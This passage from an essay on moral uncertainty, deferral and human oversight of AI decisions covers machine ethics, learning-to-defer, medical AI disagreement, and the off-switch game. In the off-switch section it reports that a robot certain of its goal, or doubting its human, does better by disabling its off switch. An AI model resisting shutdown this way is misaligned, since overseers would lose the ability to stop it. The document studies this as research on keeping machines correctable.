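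In Case I, the designers have at least 51% credence in Jurisprudence 1, which allows a ruling for either side, and up to 49% in Jurisprudence 2, which allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. The robot follows Jurisprudence 1, so it may rule for the defendant. That would be a mistake, because both theories allow a ruling for the plaintiff. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Ruling for the plaintiff dominates ruling for the defendant in this sense, but a robot that follows only Jurisprudence 1 has no basis for preferring it.

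In Case II, the two theories differ in how serious a wrong ruling would be. Jurisprudence 1 now has at least 90% credence and favours the defendant, but treats ruling for the plaintiff as only a minor mistake. Jurisprudence 2 has up to 10% credence and treats ruling for the defendant as a huge mistake. The robot still rules for the defendant, even though this has the worse expected outcome if the minor mistake counts as 1 and the huge one as 50. At credences of 90% and 10%, ruling for the defendant then has an expected severity of 5, compared with 0.9 for ruling for the plaintiff.

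The first case is more secure than the second, where ruling for the plaintiff is better only if the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one. That comparison raises the problem of k again, because the two mistakes are measured by different theories. Cox acknowledges in a footnote that jurisprudences may not share a scale, or may not have one.

Cox uses the argument to explain why people want officials to consider them as individuals. Take the man who missed an appointment while his wife was dying. Suppose an official thinks that rules should probably apply strictly, whatever his reason, but has some credence in a theory on which penalising him would be a serious wrong. The two theories differ little for most people who miss appointments. In his case, wrongly penalising him would be much worse than wrongly excusing him, so the official should waive the penalty even while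 thinking the strict theory more likely. A program that contains only the strict theory would penalise him. Cox's argument is a better defence of mercy than sympathy alone, because it gives the official a reason that would apply equally to an unlikeable claimant in the same position.

### Why uncertain judges cannot be fully candid

Cox argues that a conscientious judge who is uncertain often can't explain the real reasons for a decision. This challenges many critics of automated decisions, who say that a human can explain those reasons and an opaque machine cannot. Cox does not conclude that people should simply prefer human judges.

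In Cox's invented case, an empty driverless car is heading for a junction where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, hacks the car to make it swerve, which saves the students but injures a cyclist, Primo, who sues. Judge Hugh Mann is torn equally between two theories of law. Under the first, Turner must pay, because the law does not let people use someone's body as a mere means of saving others. Under the second, public necessity is a complete defence, so Turner owes nothing. Each theory implies that the answer is obvious and that getting it wrong would be a serious error.

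When credences and stakes are equal, it is rational for the judge to flip a coin. Suppose the coin favours Turner. A ruling that public necessity is a complete defence would be right on one of the two theories, but a ruling that the case was difficult and a coin decided it would be wrong on both, since both imply that the case was not a toss-up. So a judge who is trying to get it right leaves out the coin, and the opinion does not give the real reason for the decision. Cox (2025) argues in *Super-Dicta* that the point extends to other tie-breakers, such as which party can better afford the loss, and to judges who weigh unequal credences and stakes. Such judges, on this view, will often decide for reasons that differ from the ones in their opinions.

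The argument works only if a candid opinion is wrong under both theories. Legal scholars disagree about how much sincerity judges owe, and under a theory that greatly values sincerity, the ruling that mentioned the coin might be the best one. Cox replies, correctly, that theories can't be stretched to fit every case, but a judge might well have some credence in a theory that values sincerity this much. The argument is also much weaker outside courts. The nurse can tell the resident's family, "I wasn't sure this was right, and here is why I did it," without making the decision any worse. A written opinion that omits the coin is still useful, because Primo can appeal against the stated reasons.

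### How much to decide at once

Cox thinks the debate should move from whether humans or machines decide better to "scope of choice", meaning how much a single decision settles. A restaurant customer can order a set menu or choose dish by dish. Installing an ordinary program is like ordering the set menu because it settles thousands of cases in advance, whereas a human official can choose case by case.

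The scope of a decision can change its outcome even when nothing else changes. Suppose a judge gives equal credence to three views of a contract dispute. On the first, the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. On the second, the contract was valid but the defendant did not break it. On the third, the defendant did what the contract forbade, but the contract was invalid. If the judge decides one issue at a time, she has two-thirds credence that the contract was valid and two-thirds credence that the defendant broke its terms, so the defendant has to pay. If she decides the case as a whole, the defendant does not have to pay, because only one of the three views makes the defendant liable. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox for panels of judges, and Cox points out that it can also arise for a single judge.

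Driverless cars need a broad scope because there is no time to deliberate in a crash. Human drivers also prepare rules in advance, such as not swerving for squirrels. Cox thinks a narrower scope may suit courts better, because they exist partly to decide hard cases, and a new case can reveal that a principle everyone accepted has terrible results. Cox offers no general method for choosing the scope. A narrow scope can also make the outcome depend on who decides, a problem that gets less attention in the article. If two nurses both maximise expected choiceworthiness, but one has a credence of 0.7 in the welfare theory and the other has 0.98, whether someone tricks the resident depends on which nurse is on shift.

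### Machines with several theories

Cases I and II count against anyone who acts on a single theory, since a judge who does so makes the same mistakes as the robot. A program with credences in several theories could avoid them. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) summarises two reasons Kyle Bogosian gave in 2017 for building such programs. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate on a machine that follows one theory. The second is that when there are many rival theories, any one of them is probably false. Bogosian proposed that machines maximise expected choiceworthiness instead.

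Such a machine needs credences, and in 2021 Andreia Martinho and colleagues suggested that designers could estimate them from people's choices. A statistical model sorts people into a few groups with different moral priorities, and the size of each group becomes the machine's credence in that group's outlook. Martinho and colleagues concluded that a morally uncertain AI's decisions "should be preferred" in general to those of a morally certain one. Cox objects that this kind of approach confuses disagreement with uncertainty. If 80% of a population thought that disabled people's lives were worth less than other people's, a machine should not therefore be 80% confident that they are.

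Other designs rank moral theories by priority. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a planner must choose between stealing insulin, which is best on a utilitarian theory, and waiting, which is best on an absolutist one. If the designers rank one theory higher, the planner uses the lower one only to break ties. This solves Case I, where Jurisprudence 1 favours no option, without comparing stakes, but it does not help with Case II. If the designers rank the theories equally, the planner needs another method for choosing.

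Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the machine adjust its credences to the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right room or scarce insulin in the left room that many diabetics may need. It starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Its small computer cannot forecast reliably whether the blockade will last, so for the left room it multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 and rescales both credences to sum to 1. Utilitarianism falls to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13, and deontology rises to about 0.87. The credences for the right room do not change.

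With the paper's scores, the robot saves the patient. But it would have done so without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, so this example doesn't show that the adjustment helps. A second example shows that the adjustment can do harm. In it, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and a credence of 0.4 in another that scores them 4 and 3. The adjustment leaves these credences unchanged for the left room but changes them to 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, so the totals are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right. The robot therefore chooses the right room, although both theories favour the left.

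Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The result looks more like a reason to reject the method, because it violates dominance, as the robot judge did in Case I. The method seems to go wrong by treating an unreliable forecast as evidence against a moral theory. Doubt about the blockade is descriptive uncertainty, which a utilitarian would handle by lowering the expected number of lives the insulin would save. That changes the score but not the credence in the theory. Szabo and Modgil also acknowledge problems they do not solve, including fanaticism and the fact that a score omits a theory's reasons.

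So Cox's argument favours decision-makers, human or machine, who take several theories into account over those who don't. A machine could do this more consistently than a tired official, but its designers would still have to fix the credences, the value of k and the procedure for every case in advance. The nurse has no better way of knowing k than the designers do, but can meet a particular resident, realise that neither theory captures what is wrong, and think again.

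Cox sees promise in a newer approach, in which a machine is uncertain about what people want, acts cautiously and asks them. This approach would have kept the children out of the bin. It helps less when people don't know the answer either, and Cox says they should then be willing to admit it. Language models might still help an uncertain judge by finding conflicts between principles or features of a case that the judge has missed, though Cox warns that a flattering chatbot could make the judge overconfident.

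### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that many important choices have no best option, whereas the nurse has so far assumed that there is one and that the difficulty is finding it. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls a choice hard when the options are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) explains the main argument that two options can be unequal even when neither is better overall. Someone is choosing between working as an accountant, which pays better, and as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure. Suppose neither job seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would settle the choice. But many people would find it just as hard after the raise, so the jobs were not equal in the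 first place.

The argument is not conclusive. Someone who didn't know which job was better would also be unmoved by $500, since the unknown difference could be far larger. To rule this out, the chooser must know both lives well and still find neither better, and few people choosing a career are in that position.

Chang thinks the difference affects whether we may choose by flipping a coin. When a choice is uncertain, or the options cannot be compared, nothing about the options makes this wrong. (For uncertainty, this seems right only when the credences and stakes are balanced, as they were for Judge Mann.) When options are on a par, flipping a coin is never a proper way to choose. According to Kozlovski, the chooser has to commit to one option, for example by becoming a person who puts music before security, and the commitment creates a new reason that calculation could not have found.

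A machine that gives every option a single total cannot represent this, because one total is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person for them. Chang does not want to ban machines from making decisions, and thinks it is too late to do so. Kozlovski makes the stronger claim that people who hand hard choices to AI give up the power to shape who they are.

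This is persuasive when the chooser will live with the result. A pianist choosing between a stronger chemotherapy and one that spares her hands may be deciding what kind of life she wants, and a better forecast would not decide that for her. It is less persuasive when one person decides for another. If a benefits official faces two options that are on a par, the official's commitment to being strict is no reason for the claimant to go without money, and another official may have committed to being lenient.

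But institutions can make commitments too. Kozlovski's examples include a society deciding whether to give priority to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. A parliament could make that choice openly for intensive care beds, and hospitals could then apply it by computer. People would have made the commitment before any patient arrived, and the same commitment would apply to every patient.

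## When a model should hand a case to a person

A machine that brings in a person for hard choices, as Chang proposes, needs a way to identify them. Most of the rules engineers have written for this kind of deferral are based on the model's uncertainty, but uncertainty alone is a poor reason to hand over a case. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is as uncertain as it can be, yet a doctor could not predict the toss any better. It makes sense to ask a person only if they know something the model lacks or have the authority to make a decision that the model may not make.

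### From rejection to deferral

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for rejecting a case, meaning that the model declines to decide it. Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and a rejection d. If m is the probability of the model's likeliest answer, then answering costs 1 − m on average, so the model should reject the case whenever

m < 1 − d

If sending a scan to a radiologist is a tenth as bad as a misdiagnosis, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

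When some errors are worse than others, the cases a model should refer to a person may not be the ones where its prediction is least certain. In the earlier example, treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 1 and failing to treat an ill one carries a loss of 9. For a patient at 50% risk, treating has an expected loss of 0.5. For a patient at 10% risk, treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.9. If a referral carries a loss of 0.6, the model should choose treatment for the patient at 50% risk and refer the patient at 10%, even though the second patient has a predicted 90% chance of being healthy.

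Chow's d does not depend on how good the person receiving the case is at judging it. Learning to defer, proposed by David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and developed by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, also accounts for the person's likely errors. In the simplest version, the model hands over a case when the person is more likely to be right about it than the model is.

Suppose a hospital has 100 blurred scans and 100 clear scans from patients with unusual histories. On the blurred scans, the model is right 60% of the time and the doctor 55%. On the clear ones, the model is right 85% of the time and the doctor, who has talked to the patients, 95%. If the model hands over every case where it is less than 80% sure, the doctor gets the blurred scans and together they get 55 + 85 = 140 right, which is worse than the 145 the model would get alone. If it instead hands over each case where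 the doctor is more likely to be right, the doctor gets the clear scans and the total rises to 60 + 95 = 155.

To make this comparison, the designers need records of the doctors' decisions and the right answers. The estimates can go wrong if new doctors arrive or a longer queue makes the existing ones careless. The designers have no record of right answers for questions like whether to trick the nursing-home resident into taking his drug.

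### What a confidence score measures

A confidence score usually comes from the probability a model gives to its own answer. For yes-or-no questions, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as half the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is that probability. The score is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 90% and about 2.3 at 99%. A high score means that the patterns in the training data strongly favour one label, but that label may still be the wrong thing to predict, and nobody may be entitled to act on the prediction.

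A rule that hands a case to a person only when the model's confidence is low would miss some cases that raise moral questions. The care-planning model could assign a 99% probability to the resident living longer if the nurse hides the drug, and the nurse would still not know whether to hide it. Robodebt's central step was dividing a number by 26, which involves no uncertainty, so the rule would have let every bill go out. It would also send people many blurred scans that raise no moral question. Designers could give the model credences in several moral theories and measure its uncertainty about those too, but the result would depend on the credences and common scale they chose.

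### The off-switch game

A machine can also be uncertain about what the person it serves wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise U, but only the human knows its value.

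If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either. It helps because the human's choice depends on U. If something unrelated to U triggered the switch, such as lightning, the robot would do at least as well by following its own best guess. A robot that is certain about U learns nothing by waiting, and if it thinks the human might make a mistake, it does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers leave machines suitably uncertain about their objectives.

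Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- doing nothing: 0
- asking a perfectly informed person: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Now suppose that the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. They approve a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

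0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the value is 1. If asking also causes a delay that lowers the value by c, then e must be below (6 − c) / 14. If c is 2, the limit falls to about 0.29, and if c is 6 or more, even a perfect adviser is not worth waiting for.

The value of asking also depends on which kind of error the reviewer makes. A reviewer who approves everything never blocks a good action but lets every bad one through. Asking that reviewer is worth 2 − c, which is less than the value of acting without asking whenever the delay does any harm.

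A fixed error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. With one setting of their formula, the person would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but wrongly approve the bad one only 5% of the time, and asking would be worth about 5.6. The assumption seems reasonable for someone who would notice at once that a plan was disastrous, but it is less reasonable for moral questions, where high stakes can themselves make a decision difficult.

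The paper's example of a bad adviser is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a driverless car. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive there safely, and the toddler can't reliably correct it, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants also has a drawback. The machine would defer to people more often, but it would be worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

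### Obeying people who make mistakes

A model that has to consult a person might still be allowed to disagree with the answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person values and does what seems best for that person. When the person is imperfect and the robot's model of them is right, the second robot does better. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. Its eventual advantage is greater with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn from them.

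For example, a doctor who has ordered the same drug hundreds of times through a hospital's prescribing system might one day order ten times her usual dose. She has probably misplaced a decimal point, and filling the order as written could poison the patient. The system can at least hold the order until she confirms or corrects it.

The result depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage and made the robot more obedient. Suppose a system for recommending chemotherapy assumes that patients care only about survival. When the pianist chooses the milder drug to protect her hands, no weight on survival can explain her choice, so the system treats it as a mistake.

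Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this problem. The robot obeys during a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and calculates how often its model would have led it to obey anyway. If that happens too rarely, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should err towards obedience for now. That seems right especially for moral objections, because the objector is often pointing to something the objective leaves out.

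### Whether experts know more than the model

A doctor could notice something important that the model lacks and still be less accurate overall because they handle the rest of the record badly. Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the model's therefore does not tell us whether the doctor knows anything extra. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this extra knowledge. It pairs patients whose recorded data are the same and randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors are using only the recorded data, the swapped decisions should turn out as well as the real ones.

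They applied it to 3,617 people who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors can decide whom to admit using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. About 42% of the patients had an outcome that justified admission, such as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or death within 30 days. The doctors admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission and sent home 33% of those who didn't, compared with the 24% the doctors sent home.

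The doctors nevertheless passed the test. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, they admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. The doctors admitted the right one in 42 of those 44 pairs. One possible reason is that they asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score does not include.

This is strong evidence of extra knowledge, but the knowledge appeared in fewer than 5% of the pairs. It is also extra only relative to those nine facts, so adding a question about blood thinners might remove some of it. The test doesn't account for the possibility that admission itself changes the outcome. As Alur and colleagues point out, there may also be reasons unrelated to prediction for preferring a human decision.

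*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to actions instead of predictions. At Georgia State University, an early-warning system flagged students at risk, and in one arm of a randomised trial five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with them. The advisers recorded what they did, such as correcting a timetable or sending a student to see an instructor. The paper estimates that about two in three of these interventions plausibly drew on facts the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

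An adviser who learns that a student is failing chemistry may send that student to the instructor, and the referral will then be associated with poor grades whether or not it helps. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot show whether such referrals help. The trial found that the advising programme as a whole raised graduation rates, but it did not separate the effect of the advisers' discretion from the rest.

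### Information that would not change the decision

Information that improves a prediction may still be useless for the decision. The patient's risk is 20% and the threshold for treatment is 10%. If a doctor's examination will move the estimate to either 12% or 28%, it improves the prediction, but the recommendation is to treat in both cases. Suppose instead that it will move the estimate to 5% or 35% with equal probability. At 5%, treating does 0.5 units more harm than good. The examination avoids that net harm half the time, so it is worth 0.25 units per patient, before subtracting its cost.

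Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing what that person knows. They call this general rule boundary regret. However much the person knows, consulting them has no value if nothing they might report would change the best action.

The paper then used the chest X-ray readings of five radiologists on five conditions, which gave 25 combinations. With a decision threshold of 50%, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to improve the decision more, with an average correlation of 0.48. The threshold depends on how serious the two errors are relative to each other. With the same readings and a threshold of 83%, few of the model's estimates were close enough to the threshold for a reading to change the decision, and the radiologist's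 input had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations.

The way a hospital chooses cases for review affects how much the review helps. When radiologists could check only 10% of the images and the threshold was 50%, choosing images by boundary regret led to 88 more correct decisions per 1,000 images than no review. Choosing the images nearest the threshold led to 74 more, choosing those where the radiologist was likely to add most information led to 46 more, and choosing at random led to 39 more. These gains were large partly because the model was often wrong. At a threshold of 17%, choosing the images nearest the threshold did almost as well as using boundary regret, and it is much easier.

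### Two scores for the same applicant

Handing a case to a person also achieves little if that person just adopts the model's number. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. They trained two models of about equal accuracy on slightly different years of data. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, but not how uncertain it was.

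Among applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. So the arbitrary choice of model seems to have had little influence on who got in. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, and an increase of one percentage point, which would raise that rate by about a quarter, is still consistent with the data.

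Lee and colleagues also acknowledge two possible explanations for the result. The officers may have sensibly discounted small differences between scores, or they may have paid the scores little attention, in which case they would have ignored good information along with the noise. We also can't tell from the experiment whether warning officers that a score was uncertain would have made them look more closely. The university presented the scores as a rough guide to where to direct attention, and officers might behave differently if the system recommended a decision.

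### Unequal effects of handing over uncertain cases

A confidence rule can fail a group of people by handing over too few of their cases. Jones and colleagues studied five datasets, including one of chest X-rays used to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and they are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

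As the models answered fewer cases, keeping those they were most confident about, average accuracy rose in all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, however, it rose slowly in one dataset, moved up and down in three (including the X-rays), and fell in one. To see how it can fall, suppose a model is right about 45 of 100 patients in this group. If it hands over the 50 it is least confident about, and was right about 30 of those, it is right about only 15 of the 50 it keeps, or 30%, and the doctor never sees the 35 patients about whom it is confidently wrong.

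Each of these groups combines a condition with a misleading clue, such as fluid without a tube, and need not be an ethnic or social minority. The same thing could happen to a minority if the model had learned a shortcut that works badly for them. Jones and colleagues found that training a model to do well on its worst group largely fixed the problem, and confidence rules then helped every group. But this training requires the designers to know which group each case belongs to.

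A rule can also burden a group by sending too many of that group's cases to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that withholds a model's prediction from its staff whenever confidence is low. Applicants from groups with short or patchy credit records will more often get low-confidence predictions. They will wait longer, and their applications will depend more on the judgement, and perhaps the prejudices, of individual loan officers.

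Under Britain's Equality Act, a rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think withholding predictions would probably fail this test, because the lender has a less discriminatory option, which is to show staff the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. They call this selective friction. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group might itself be unlawful.

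The legal argument is careful, but it relies on hypothetical cases, and only testing can show whether warnings discriminate less. The paper notes that people often misread confidence figures. A loan officer, for example, might treat "low confidence" as a mark against the applicant. Whether review is a burden depends on what the reviewers do. An applicant whom the model would have refused may be glad to wait for a person to check their payslip, so equal referral rates are not obviously the right aim.

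### A trigger for moral reasons

Shah and colleagues take the values as fixed in their calculations, and they warn that using a contested objective would direct too little review to some groups. In their framework, what the person knows changes the estimate of p but not the threshold. A moral reason often changes the threshold instead, as it did for the patient at 20% risk who counted the harm of unnecessary treatment as 4. A rule that hands over cases only when p is in doubt will not pick out this patient.

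A model could hand a case to a person when the values that reasonable people hold would lead to different recommendations. Surgeons' thresholds for the advanced ovarian operation ran from 5% to 40%, so a model could flag every woman whose estimate falls between those figures. It would flag the woman at 20% but not a woman at 60%, who would get the same advice from all of those surgeons and would still have a right to refuse. A flagged decision should go to the woman herself, because another surgeon would only bring another threshold. The model will flag almost everyone if designers make the range very wide, but by making it narrow they would settle the disputed question themselves.

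Side constraints need a different trigger, because they depend on the kind of action, not on how close the numbers are. Designers could list actions that always need a person's agreement, such as deceiving a patient or treating one without consent, and the model would have to recognise these in its recommendations however confident it was. For these actions, the person's authority matters more than their accuracy. In the off-switch example, asking is not worthwhile if the person errs more than 43% of the time. But the hospital must ask patients before enrolling them in the sepsis trial even if half of them would choose badly, because nobody else can give their permission.

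No list will cover every case that a model should hand to a person. The man who missed an appointment while his wife was dying had a reason that the program's designers may never have thought to record, and the program cannot flag a reason it has no field for. He needs a way to send the case to a person himself, and that person needs the power to cancel the penalty.

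## What a clinician should do when the model disagrees

A doctor and a model sometimes reach different answers about the same case. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) give an invented example in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after a bad experience with blood thinners, is afraid of bleeding.

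Both recommendations are defensible. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. PE-TER is hypothetical, and we assume that it performs about as well as clinicians and that doctors have used it routinely for more than five years.

### Deferring to the model

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, consider future systems that are more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than the best doctors. They argue that a specialist should adopt such a system's reading of a brain scan for the same reason that an unsure general practitioner should adopt the specialist's. This duty to defer holds only when other things are equal, and they mention possible exceptions, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode. They also argue that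 if nobody can explain the system's reasoning, the duty conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together, because the doctor cannot share that reasoning with the patient.

In 2020 Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discussed a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree, with similar confidence, about a possible skin cancer. They thought the dermatologist could reasonably defer to the algorithm even then, because its developers had probably trained it on the opinions of several experts.

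Bjerring and Busch's argument does not require Dr Parker to defer, because PE-TER performs only as well as clinicians. She may also have better evidence than PE-TER, since she has examined the patient and heard about the earlier experience with blood thinners. Bjerring and Busch cite a system for retinal scans that erred in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patients' histories and notes. In the embolism case, Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy. This patient has bad kidneys and has bled before, so that would be a good reason not to defer, whatever PE-TER's average accuracy.

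### Letting the doctor overrule

The EU (in Article 14 of its AI Act), the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all want people to be able to override a medical model. Overrides catch some of the model's errors, take little time and leave an identifiable person responsible. In interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), several patients and cardiologists also said that doctors should always check a model's results and overrule them when necessary.

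A power to overrule the model when "necessary" gives Dr Parker no guidance on when to use it, and a doctor who dislikes algorithms could use it every time. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They found no well-documented medical equivalent. They also object that overruling encourages doctors to see only two options, following the advice or dismissing it. If Dr Parker dismisses PE-TER's advice, she may never consider a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

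### Asking another doctor

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, a doctor may proceed if the model confirms their diagnosis, but must get a second opinion from another physician if the model contradicts it.

Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons, whereas a model does not respond to reasons. They imagine a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. Kempt and Nagel think we would not let the doctor simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because nobody could now answer for it. In their view, a doctor is in much the same position when a model disagrees without explaining why.

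Whether the rule improves accuracy depends on the second doctor. Suppose the first doctor is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 80% of the time and the model 90%, and their errors are independent. Among 100 patients, both are right about 72, both are wrong about 2, and they disagree about 26. The model is right about 18 of those 26, so sending them to a second doctor beats deferring to the model only if that doctor gets more than 18 right. A second doctor who is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the others' would get about 21, but one who tends to make the same mistakes as the first might get only 13.

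Nobody reviews the 2 patients whom both the doctor and the model got wrong. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement with the model needs justification and scrutiny, just as disagreement does. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, cite an estimate that doctors accept a model's confirmation of their own error in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the model are. The problem gets worse if the doctor sees the model's answer first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, warn that doctors could then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to an answer.

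The rule doesn't work well for Dr Parker because embolism treatment is most effective when it starts promptly, and a second doctor may not be free. That doctor might also recommend a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, which would leave her with three opinions to reconcile.

### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules are mistaken because they rely on an authority to settle the disagreement. They would first ask why the doctor and the model disagree. The reason may be uncertainty about a fact, evidence that only one of them used, or a difference between the doctor's values and those built into the model.

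Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe what looks like a disagreement about a fact. A 68-year-old has symptoms that could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects a gut problem and would send the patient home, while the model flags a heart problem and recommends admission. The patient's preferences can't settle which organ is causing the symptoms, but more tests might. If the tests are quick and safe, even a fairly confident doctor should order them, since missing a heart problem could be fatal. Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) most often said they would investigate further when a model contradicted them, and another common answer was to seek a second opinion.

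The embolism case may involve all three kinds of disagreement. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients and counts a dangerous clot and a serious bleed as equally bad.

| Per 1,000 patients | Monitoring only | Short course | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous further clots | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Serious bleeds at the usual rate | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Total harm at the usual rate | 50 | 32 | 30 |
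| Total harm if bleeding is twice as likely | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| Total harm if bleeding is three times as likely | 50 | 56 | 70 |

If PE-TER read only the scan, it would use the usual rate of bleeding and recommend the full dose. Dr Parker knows about the earlier bleed. If that doubles the risk, the short course is best, and if it triples the risk, monitoring is best. She should add the missing history and run the model again, or discount its recommendation if she can't.

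Suppose Dr Parker and the model agree that bleeding is no more likely than usual, but the patient considers a serious bleed twice as bad as a clot. The totals are the same as when bleeding is twice as likely, so the short course is again the better choice. She can learn this weighting only from the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that PE-TER's advice might lead Dr Parker to choose the short course. This would be a sensible use of the advice, but a compromise between two recommendations can still be wrong. The table shows that, with triple the bleeding risk, the short course does more harm than monitoring.

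Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement with the model. That probably depends on the kind of disagreement. Because the patient's fear of bleeding bears directly on the choice, Dr Parker should explain the two risks and mention that PE-TER favours the full dose. But it would be unfair to ask the 68-year-old to decide whether the doctor's or the model's assessment of the symptoms is correct.

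Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not adopt one protocol for every disagreement. That seems right, but a doctor with a deteriorating patient may have no time to work out what kind of disagreement it is. Hospitals still need a default for emergencies, and for some conditions that default could reasonably be to follow the model.

### Whether claims about accuracy are inflated

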